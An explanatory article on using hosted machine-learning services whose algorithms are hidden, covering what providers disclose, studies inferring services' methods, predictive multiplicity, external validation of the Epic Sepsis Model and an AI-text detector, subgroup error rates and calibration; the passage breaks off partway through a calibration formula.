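# Relying on a hosted machine-learning service without knowing the algorithm behind it

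## What is a hosted machine-learning service, and what does it keep from its users?

A hosted machine-learning service is a machine-learning system that runs on the seller's computers and that customers reach over the internet. Much of the technical literature calls this arrangement "machine learning as a service". A customer sends in data (an email, a photograph, a row of figures about a loan applicant, a question in plain English) and gets back a prediction, a score or a passage of text. The provider is the company that runs the service, and the user is whoever sends the data and acts on the answer. Often the answer concerns somebody else (the affected person), such as the loan applicant, who has no dealings with the provider.

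Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI’s Black Box* describes three components of machine learning: an algorithm that finds patterns, the training data it finds them in, and the resulting model. Users deal only with the model, usually remotely. If they can only send inputs and see outputs, they have black-box access. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers set by training), so anyone can download and run it. The model may still be opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Researchers do not fully understand how large neural networks arrive at their outputs, even when the weights are public. Users of a hosted service face the provider's secrecy as well as any opacity in the model itself.

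### One request, from data to label

A firm might use a hosted service to separate spam from ordinary mail, one of the uses that Google (2012) suggested for an early service, the Prediction API. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program calls another.) The firm first uploads a file of old messages, each marked "spam" or "not spam". The provider runs a learning algorithm on the file and places the resulting model at an endpoint, a network address at which it serves one named model. The firm's mail program then sends every new message to that address.

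Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, describe the rest of the journey in general terms. A step called feature extraction turns the raw message into a list of numbers **x**, for instance a count of how often each word occurs. The model then turns **x** into one number between 0 and 1 for each possible class, an estimate of the probability that the message belongs to that class. The class with the highest number becomes the label. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest models, with two classes, the number for "spam" is

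1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)),

where **w** holds one weight per word and β is a constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that "free" has a weight of 1.2 and "invoice" a weight of 0.7, that β is −0.5, and that the message contains "free" twice and "invoice" once. The sum in the exponent is 2.6, the formula gives 0.93, and the service returns "spam, 0.93".

The 0.93 is the confidence score, the service's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The same weights produce the score and the label, so the score is not an independent check on the label. A user can take the score at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of all the answers scored 0.9, for example, nine in ten should be correct. A model that gives every answer a score of 0.99 and is right four times in five is fairly accurate but badly calibrated.

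A score usually leads to action only if it passes a cut-off. A firm worried about losing real mail might discard only messages scored above 0.95, so this message would get through. If the provider sets the cut-off and returns only the label, the user sees neither the score nor the cut-off.

### Five things a provider can hide

It helps to keep apart the several things that "not knowing the algorithm" can mean:

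- the learning algorithm, which turned examples into a model (a logistic regression, a decision tree, a neural network);
- the trained model, meaning its structure and its weights;
- the training data;
- the settings around the model, such as cut-offs, instructions that the provider puts in front of the user's text, and filters that block or divert some requests;
- the machinery that serves the model: whose computers answer, with what software and by what route.

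A user can know one of these without knowing the others. Scientific American notes that the algorithm is often public, so hiding it protects little, and developers tend to hide the model or the data instead. Settings can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, from 2026, presents two language models with the same capabilities and price, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for dangerous content. Someone who had all the underlying model's weights still couldn't predict how Fable 5 would respond to a request that the classifiers might or might not flag.

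Providers keep their methods secret largely for commercial reasons. Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Chiron* that providers charge for each call to a model and would lose business if customers had their own copy of it, and that they may also regard their models and configurations as intellectual property. Even so, outsiders can sometimes infer the hidden method from the outputs.

### Services that train on the customer's data

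Google released the Prediction API in 2011, according to Cloud Academy's *Google Prediction API provides a RESTful interface to build Machine Learning models*, and Amazon and Microsoft followed some years later. BigML, a start-up, sold a similar service. Customers of all these services supplied the training data, so they knew what their models were trained on. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions, and those buyers had black-box access to a model without knowing its training data.

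How much else the customer learned varied widely between platforms. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity vs. Performance*, compared six platforms by which steps they let the customer control: preparing the data, selecting features, choosing a type of classifier and tuning its parameters. Google's customers controlled none of these steps and simply uploaded a file, clicked once and received a model. Hunt and colleagues likewise found that Google's users had no information about how the provider designed or trained the model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, observed that the provider might choose the type of model to suit the file. Two uploads by the same customer could then produce different types of model without the customer knowing.

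Amazon disclosed slightly more. Its documentation named logistic regression as the method, though the service did not specify the classifier during training. Customers could adjust a few settings, including the number of training passes and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on complexity that makes a model less likely to memorise its training examples). Microsoft's Azure ML was far more open about which classifiers it offered, letting customers choose among nine and control nearly every step, but it did not disclose how the learning algorithms were implemented. BigML had only four classifiers, but Tramèr and colleagues found that its customers could download the finished model and see the range, mean and standard deviation of each input. Shokri and colleagues wrote that nobody could download the models from these platforms, which was true of Google and Amazon but not of BigML.

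Most of these products have since closed:

- Google shut the Prediction API down on April 30, 2018, as Google states in the notice on its old software package, and sent users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine. That product became AI Platform, as Apache Airflow's *Google Cloud AI Platform Operators* records, and Google Cloud in turn set January 31, 2025 as the end of AI Platform's legacy prediction service, after which it would delete all models stored there.
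- Amazon has stopped updating Amazon ML and accepts no new customers, though existing ones may carry on, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*
- Microsoft retired its version on August 31, 2024, the date in Microsoft's *Machine Learning Studio (classic)*.
- BigML survives. In BigML's *2025* (2025), a year-end post, the company describes a platform still in business and in classrooms.

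A Prediction API customer had no copy of the model to take elsewhere when the service closed, only the original training file.

### Ready-made predictions and language models

A second sort of service needs no training data from the user. The provider has already built a model for a common task, such as transcribing speech, recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a review is favourable or scoring a risk, and the user sends the item to be processed. AWS's *Amazon Machine Learning Documentation* currently groups such products under headings like language, computer vision and data extraction. These services are simpler to use than the older ones, but they can be harder to test. Customers who train a model on their own labelled examples can hold some back to test it, as Hunt and colleagues assumed any sensible customer would. But a firm that buys ready-made sentiment scores may have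 no labelled examples, in which case it has to collect some before it can test the service.

Language-model services are the newest kind and by far the most general. The user sends text, and the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The service picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some services also return the logarithm of a token's probability, called its log probability. This is the closest thing a language model has to a confidence score, but it measures how likely the wording is to come next rather than how likely the statement is to be true.

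Many of these models now produce long reasoning before the answer, and providers hide most of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that developers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see. Anthropic returns a summary at most, omits even that by default on many models, and charges the same either way. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason when it began hiding reasoning in September 2024. Willison, a developer, objected in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that hiding how a model had evaluated his prompt felt like "a big step backwards". Providers that host models choose to hide the reasoning and have no technical need to, since anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, can read its raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* shows.

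Users can now also get a model through companies other than its maker. Amazon resells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through its Bedrock platform, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's launch date and earliest end-of-life date on Bedrock. A router such as the one in Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* passes a request for a named model to one of several providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast version on Google Cloud in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. Requests for the same model name can therefore run on different firms' computers, and a user who buys from a reseller also depends on the reseller to deliver the model it names.

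### Why people use them

The reasons for using a hosted service have hardly changed since the first ones appeared. *MLBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a hosted service as one where users specify the task and leave the provider to work out how to do it. Users need no specialist staff or machines of their own, and they pay by use. In 2016, Google's minimum price for selling predictions was 50 cents per thousand. Hunt and colleagues add that expertise in machine learning is scarce and often unrelated to the main work of those who hold the data, such as biomedical researchers.

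The engineer Erik Bernhardsson (2015) argued in *Black Box Machine Learning in the Cloud* that these services solved the easy part of the problem, because turning a messy business question into a clean table of data is usually harder than fitting a model to it. He had worked on predicting which customers would leave, and found that even a good prediction gave the business little to act on. He also doubted that any secret method could stay ahead of some 10,000 academic researchers, and expected free image classifiers to match the paid ones within a year. He made exceptions for providers that served a narrow niche, owned data nobody else could gather, or solved a real infrastructure problem for their customers.

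The closures listed above seem to support him, but only weakly, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft each steered customers to a larger platform of their own. His exceptions have held up better than his general verdict. A leading language model needs data and computing power that nearly all its users lack, and when a model's maker does not publish its weights, a hosted service is the only lawful way to use it.

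### What providers disclosed in 2026

Documentation for the current language models is long and practical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* covers prices, limits and supported tools, and Anthropic's *Models overview* does the same for the Claude models; neither gives a model's size or architecture. On one point users of OpenAI's most capable model get less than Google's customers got in 2016. Google attached a confidence score to its predictions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove any request for log probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and on Astra they cannot turn reasoning off. (They can on some cheaper models, such as GPT-6 Luna.)

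Promises about versions are firmer. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic guarantees that the model behind an identifier stays the same for as long as the identifier exists, except for aliases, which are convenience names it accepts for some earlier models. Its specification page *Claude Fable 5* also gives an earliest retirement date. Some diversions to other models are public too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics.

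| Matter | What the user is told | What the user is not told |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, price and limits; OpenAI allows up to 922,000 tokens in and 128,000 out for Astra | Size, architecture, weights |
| Training data | A cutoff date: April 30, 2026 for Astra on OpenAI's page, January 2026 for Fable 5 on Anthropic's | Which texts and images went in |
| Version | Anthropic fixes the model behind each identifier; OpenAI lists a single snapshot of Astra | The date of the Astra snapshot |
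| Filters and monitoring | Anthropic announces the fallback model; OpenAI announces that it monitors Astra for misalignment (conduct its developers did not intend) | The workings of the filters and monitors |
| Reasoning | Its cost, and from Anthropic sometimes a summary | The raw text |
| Confidence | Nothing for Astra, under the rules in OpenAI's guide | Log probabilities |
| Hosting | Which clouds carry the model and, for Fable 5.2, which company manages it, as Anthropic lists | Which machines and software answered a given request |

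## Does it matter which learning method the service uses?

The choice of method matters a great deal on some data and hardly at all on other data. In the usual example where it matters, each point has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the points of one class form a ring around a cluster of points from the other class. A service trained on these points has to label new ones from their coordinates.

Logistic regression, the method in the spam example above, cannot do this. With the cut-off at a probability of one half, it puts a point in one class if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β is above zero and in the other if it is below, so the boundary between the classes is a straight line. Suppose the ring passes through (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the cluster includes the centre, (0, 0). The sums at these points are β + w₁, β − w₁ and β. The third is the average of the first two, so if the sums at both ring points are above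 zero, the sum at the centre is too. More training data would not help, because no choice of weights classifies all three points correctly.

A decision tree can enclose the cluster in a box. It applies yes-or-no tests to one feature at a time, and four tests are enough (whether x₁ is above −0.6, whether it is below 0.6, and the same two for x₂). A kernel method, which labels a new point by its similarity to the training points, can enclose the cluster in a smooth curve.

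On other data the flexible methods do worse. Suppose a straight line separates two classes, but one label in ten is wrong at random, in both the training data and later data. Predictions from a method that finds the line will differ from 10% of the new labels, and no method can do better. A nearest-neighbour method gives each new point the label of the closest training point. Away from the line, this prediction differs from the new point's label whenever exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The error nearly doubles because the method copies noise from the training data, a fault called overfitting. Non-linear methods have settings that limit overfitting, but someone has to choose them well.

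### How the automatic services chose

Yao and colleagues tried to infer from a service's answers which kind of method it had applied to a file. Between October 2016 and February 2017 they tested six platforms: Amazon, BigML, Google, Microsoft, PredictionIO and Automatic Business Modeler (ABM), which was as automatic as Google's. They used 119 two-class datasets from fields such as life science, computer games and finance, ranging in size from 15 to 245,057 examples. The platforms trained models on 70% of each dataset, and the researchers tested the models on the other 30%.

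They scored the platforms by F-score, because accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the other, as it was in many of the datasets. The F-score combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are positive) with recall (the share of positive items that the model flags):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are spam, and a filter flags 80 messages, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, its F-score is 0.67 and its accuracy is 94%. A filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of 90% but an F-score of 0.

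Yao and colleagues trained each service on datasets that included a ring around a cluster and a noisy pair of classes that a straight line separates. To see the boundary each service had learned, they had it label every point on a 100-by-100 grid and plotted the results. On the ring data, Google's boundary was a circle and ABM's was a rectangle. On the other dataset, both were straight lines. Both services were therefore adapting their method to the data. From the shapes, the researchers guessed that Google had used a kernel method on the ring and ABM a tree-based method.

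A plot like this works only with two features. For the rest, the researchers used models whose method they knew to train a separate detector on each dataset, which told linear from non-linear methods by their predictions and scores. The detectors were reliable on 64 of the 119 datasets. On the others, linear and non-linear methods performed too similarly to tell apart, so the choice between them mattered less. On those 64, the researchers inferred that Google had used a linear method 39 times and ABM 44 times. The inferred type of method differed between the two services on 15 datasets. None of the providers confirmed these inferences, but the detectors had scored above 0.96 on test cases with known answers.

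Yao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression and a decision tree to each dataset, both with default settings, and kept whichever performed better. This very simple rule beat Google on 43 of the 64 datasets and ABM on 48.

This result is embarrassing for services sold on making the choice for the customer, but it is weaker evidence of wrong choices than it looks. On 21 of the 43 datasets where the rule beat Google, both had picked the same family of methods (linear or non-linear), so Google's lower score must have had another cause, such as poor parameter settings. On the other 22, switching family could have raised Google's F-score by 20% on average. The researchers also compared the rule with the best result that any method in the service's chosen family could reach, and the rule still won on only 3 datasets for Google and 4 for ABM. In the remaining cases, better tuning might have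 been enough to match the rule. The paper also does not specify whether the rule picked its winner using the test data, which would have given it an advantage that no real customer has.

### Amazon's curved boundary

AWS's *Learning Algorithm* names logistic regression as the service's method, but Yao and colleagues found that Amazon produced a non-linear boundary on the ring data. Their detectors also classed most of Amazon's models as non-linear on 10 of the 64 datasets. The researchers suspected that Amazon had added something non-linear to logistic regression or was using another method.

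The most likely explanation is a step Amazon carried out before training. Tramèr and colleagues report that, by default, Amazon used quantile binning, which splits each numerical feature into ranges holding equal numbers of training examples and gives each range its own weight. AWS's *Data Transformations Reference* explains the purpose with an example: the chance that a customer buys a book may not rise or fall steadily with the age of their account. In the ring example, the middle ranges of x₁ and x₂ can get high weights and the outer ranges low ones. The sum is then high near the centre and low all around it, so the boundary forms a closed loop with stepped edges. Tramèr and colleagues also found that a logistic regression on binned inputs matched Amazon's model of a circles dataset on every input they tested.

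If so, Amazon's documentation was correct, but a customer who read "logistic regression" and expected a straight boundary would have been wrong. How a service processes the inputs can matter as much as the learning method it then applies.

### Control helps some customers and hurts others

The same study also gives reasons to leave the choice to the provider. The table shows average F-scores across all 119 datasets. For the platforms that offered settings, the default is logistic regression with its standard parameters. The last row is for scikit-learn, a free software library the researchers ran on their own machines.

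| Platform | Default settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| Google | 0.706 | no settings to change |
| ABM | 0.694 | no settings to change |
| BigML | 0.688 | 0.789 |
| PredictionIO | 0.672 | 0.828 |
| Microsoft | 0.655 | 0.837 |
| scikit-learn | 0.672 | 0.839 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the automatic services, Google and ABM, outperformed their rivals' default settings. Their figures support this for three of the four rivals, but Amazon's default beat both services. A customer who didn't want to adjust anything would still have done better with Google than with an untuned model from Microsoft.

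Well-tuned models did much better than either automatic service, but the right-hand column overstates what customers could expect because they have to choose their settings before seeing the test results. The column shows the best test score on each dataset among all the combinations of settings tried, more than 17,000 for Microsoft.

More control also made bad results possible. The average F-score across all the datasets ranged from 0.49 to 0.75, depending on which combination of Microsoft's settings the researchers used. The choice of classifier alone accounted for more than 80% of that spread. No classifier was best on every dataset. With Microsoft's default parameters, boosted decision trees came first most often, but on only about half the datasets. Trying three of Microsoft's classifiers at random and keeping the best was enough to avoid the worst results, giving an average F-score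 of 0.76, about 5% below the result of trying them all.

### Today's automatic services

The successors of the discontinued platforms are called AutoML, short for automated machine learning. Google Cloud moved AutoML Tables, which builds models from tables of data, into its Vertex AI platform and shut down the old version in July 2024. In 2025 it closed its AutoML products for text and video and directed those customers to Gemini, Google's family of language models, which they adapt with instructions or further training. With Gemini, neither the customer nor Google has to choose between a linear and a non-linear classifier.

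Vendors still sell automatic model-building. AI Magazine's *Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), an entry in a list of ten AutoML tools, covers Vertex AI under its new name. But a place on a trade magazine's list doesn't measure accuracy, and the 2017 scores don't show how well current products choose a learning method. Anyone can still run the test by training a service on a ring and a cluster, sending it a grid of points and looking at the boundary.

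### Equal accuracy, different answers

A user who knows the method and has measured its accuracy may still not know whether one person's result depended on an arbitrary choice. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) study what they call predictive multiplicity, where several models perform almost equally well on a prediction problem but give conflicting answers about individual cases. Such a training problem is underspecified, meaning that the data and the instruction to make few errors do not determine a single model.

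Their definition starts from a baseline model h₀ with error rate R(h₀) and a small tolerance ε. Any model of the same general type whose error rate is at most R(h₀) + ε counts as a competitor. There is predictive multiplicity if at least one competitor disagrees with h₀ about at least one case in the training data. They measure its extent in two ways:

- ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor disagrees with h₀;
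- discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor disagrees with h₀.

A toy example in the paper has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class. No straight line separates the classes, so a linear model can get at most three corners right. Four linear models do so, each wrong about a different corner. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on 50 points, and every point gets conflicting labels from the four. A person at any corner could therefore get either answer, depending on which model the developer kept.

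The effect is large in some real data. Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets on whether people in the American criminal justice system would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. One came from records that ProPublica had published in an investigation of COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants' risk. In that dataset, the most accurate linear model of rearrest was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases. When competing models were allowed an error rate up to one percentage point higher, switching to a single competitor could change 17% of the predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one competitor (the ambiguity). Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

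Because of the tolerance, not all of these competitors were exactly as accurate as the baseline. Marx and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model slightly less accurate in training may turn out better in use. They also describe two models that had the same training error and the same test error, to a tenth of a percentage point, but disagreed on whether a particular defendant would be rearrested.

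The researchers got their percentages by deliberately searching all possible linear models for disagreement, and a provider's ordinary choices would probably produce less disagreement. When they fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on complexity to the same COMPAS data, the ambiguity fell to 10% and the discrepancy to 7%. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how often routine tuning changes someone's result, but they leave out competing models that a different training procedure might find. Every model in the study was linear, so knowing that a service uses a linear method would not remove the problem.

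Accuracy limits the discrepancy. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance, or 2R(h₀) + ε. If the baseline errs 2% of the time and the tolerance is 1%, no single competing model can change more than 5% of the predictions. For the COMPAS model the limit is 66.4%, which rules out very little. Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In a second COMPAS dataset, on rearrest for violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants got conflicting predictions from models within the tolerance, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

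*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the idea from yes-or-no answers to scores, pointing out that models can agree on every yes-or-no answer and still assign the same person conflicting risks. How large a gap counts as a conflict depends on the use. A difference of five percentage points might not matter to a lender that only approves or refuses loans, but it could matter to one that uses the score to set the interest rate.

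Adding a further criterion does not always single out one of the competing models. When Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-American defendants and others, 102 competitors were within one percentage point of the best on that measure. They recommend that developers report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the error rate, so that those in charge can decide whether to give people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, or not to use the model. A customer who supplied the training file can roughly check for such conflicts by fitting several models to it and listing the people whose predictions change. A firm that buys ready-made risk scores has no training file, so it has to ask the provider to do this.

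## How accurate is the service on the user's own data?

Providers often advertise a single accuracy figure, such as 98%. This is the share of correct answers in one test, and it may not hold for the user's own data. The provider may have tested the service on different kinds of people or documents, or counted a different outcome as correct. The training data may have included the test cases and their answers. The service can also have a high average accuracy but fail often on a small group.

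A user can check the service's accuracy through external validation, in which people other than the model's maker test it on data from the place where it will be used. This requires only black-box access and cases with known correct answers.

### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold subscriptions to a service for detecting whether a person or an AI program had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, accused the company of lacking evidence for the figure. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado did not build or train the model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on abstracts of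 research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The students tested the model on academic and non-academic text and published the results. The advertised 98.3% accuracy came from the academic text. On non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text but, according to the FTC, never tested it on such text.

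The students had kept their training data out of the tests, so 98.3% may well have been a fair measure of how the model did on research abstracts. Workado mistakenly applied the figure to other kinds of writing. A customer who knew which model the service used could have looked up the lower figures for free.

The FTC was also careless with the numbers. When it announced the case, it gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said that "the product did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model detected, and a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written text. If the 74.5% comes from the same test, and the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts.

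The FTC's *Decision and Order* records that Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on the figures. The final order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work.

### Test cases that were in the training data

Testing a method on its training data can give a misleadingly high score. The nearest-neighbour method described above scores 100% on such a test because each training point's nearest neighbour is itself, so the method reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. On new points in the earlier example, it disagreed with 18% of the labels.

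Language models can memorise parts of their training data. Much of that data comes from the internet and may include published tests along with their answers, so a high score on such a test could come from memory. Users usually can't check whether a test was included, because providers keep the training data secret. They can avoid the problem by testing the service on records that have never been public, or that date from after the model's training cutoff.

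### Predicting what doctors already know

Hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to score patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can make organs fail. Epic Systems supplies it as part of its patient-record software, so the case shows the effects of secrecy more than of hosting. The model was only partly secret. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into it, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and outside researchers knew that the first version was a form of logistic regression. But a hospital could not tell from the method alone how well the model would work on its own patients.

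Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for this version, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

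Andrew Wong and other researchers at Michigan tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6 out of 100, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

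Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. However, Jercich notes that the threshold they used, 6, was within the range Epic recommended. A different threshold also would not have improved the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also left out scores from after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the disagreement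 was about how to define the onset and timing of sepsis.

A later study by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, shows the effect of timing most clearly. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospital, kept the alert threshold at 6, and changed only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases caught |
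|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before both the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the answer. Scores produced after treatment begins make the model look accurate but are little help to the doctor who began it. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a treatment, or a test that suggested they suspected sepsis, before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before such orders, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing would. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because early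 scores also use fewer measurements, which makes prediction harder for any model.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four American health systems that had tuned it first. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

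| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version were a reasonable guide to its performance. The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But most of the new version's alarms were still false, and no single threshold suited all four health systems. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

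The 60% figure excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored any score from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model gave a timely alert for about 42% of patients with sepsis.

The hospitals were also acting on the alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the same tests and antibiotics that researchers later use to identify sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably not large.

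In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by running the new version without showing its scores to doctors. They covered 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, 0.94 under one based on Medicare's rules for judging hospitals, and 0.85 under the CDC's. The share of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition. A hospital that wants to improve its Medicare ratings could therefore get different results from the same model than one that wants to find infections early.

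### Averages and the groups inside them

The 0.89 in that study covers very different patients. About two-thirds went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and few of those had sepsis. A model can fairly easily rank a gravely ill person above someone with a sprained wrist. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, who included 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. For a hospital that cares mostly about admitted patients, the lower figure is a better guide to the model's performance.

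A service's average accuracy can hide poor results for one group. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial services that label a face as male or female. It reported results for each combination of skin tone and gender. According to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the services were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on more than 30% of darker-skinned women.

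With invented but similar figures, suppose a service is wrong about 30% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women make up 2% of the provider's test photographs, the overall error rate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.6%,

and the provider can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98.4%. A user half of whose customers are darker-skinned women would see errors on 15.5% of faces. No one has to lie for this to happen, and the user can't correct for it without separate error rates for each group.

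Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in 2019. The companies named in *Gender Shades* had updated their services in response to the public criticism, and the gaps had shrunk considerably, especially for darker-skinned women. The 2018 error rates therefore no longer described those services. An update can make a user's own test results out of date in the same way.

More recent work suggests that the conditions for such failures remain, though it is weaker evidence about the services now on sale. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) tested a research model that recognises facial expressions, using a standard collection of photographs in which only about 2% of people had dark skin. The share of expressions the model recognised correctly differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups. This gap is smaller than the one in *Gender Shades*, but the task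 was different and the model was not a commercial product.

*Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate skin tones in several widely used face datasets on a ten-point scale. None of the datasets, including those built specifically to test fairness, had a substantial share of people in the five darkest tones. The estimates depend on the classifier, but a provider that tests its service on such photographs will mostly measure how well it works on lighter-skinned people.

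### Why most alarms can be false

Even the better sepsis model was wrong about most of the patients it flagged, largely because few patients have sepsis. The same thing happens with any rare condition. Suppose a service looks for something that 2% of cases have. It catches 90% of the cases that have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those that don't (its specificity). Out of 1,000 cases:

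- 20 have the condition, and the service flags 18 of them;
- 980 do not, and the service wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 49.

The service raises 67 alarms and 18 are right, or about 27%. In general, if *p* is the share of cases with the condition (the prevalence, or base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)).

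With a prevalence of 20%, the same service would raise 180 true alarms and 40 false ones per 1,000 cases, so 82% of its alarms would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of cases with and without the condition, 95% would be right. A provider that tests on such a set can truthfully advertise that result, but for a user with a prevalence of 2%, nearly three in four alarms will be wrong. How much this matters depends on how serious a missed case is and how people respond to alarms.

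Users who know a service's sensitivity and specificity can put their own prevalence into the formula. The answer is only approximate, because sensitivity and specificity also vary from place to place. In the four-system test of the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues fixed the sensitivity at 60% at every system and got specificities from 83% to 96%.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score can spare the user this arithmetic, but only if the service is well calibrated on the user's own cases.

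To measure calibration, a user takes answers whose correctness is known, sorts them into groups by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share of answers that were right. One common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in group b − average score in group b|,

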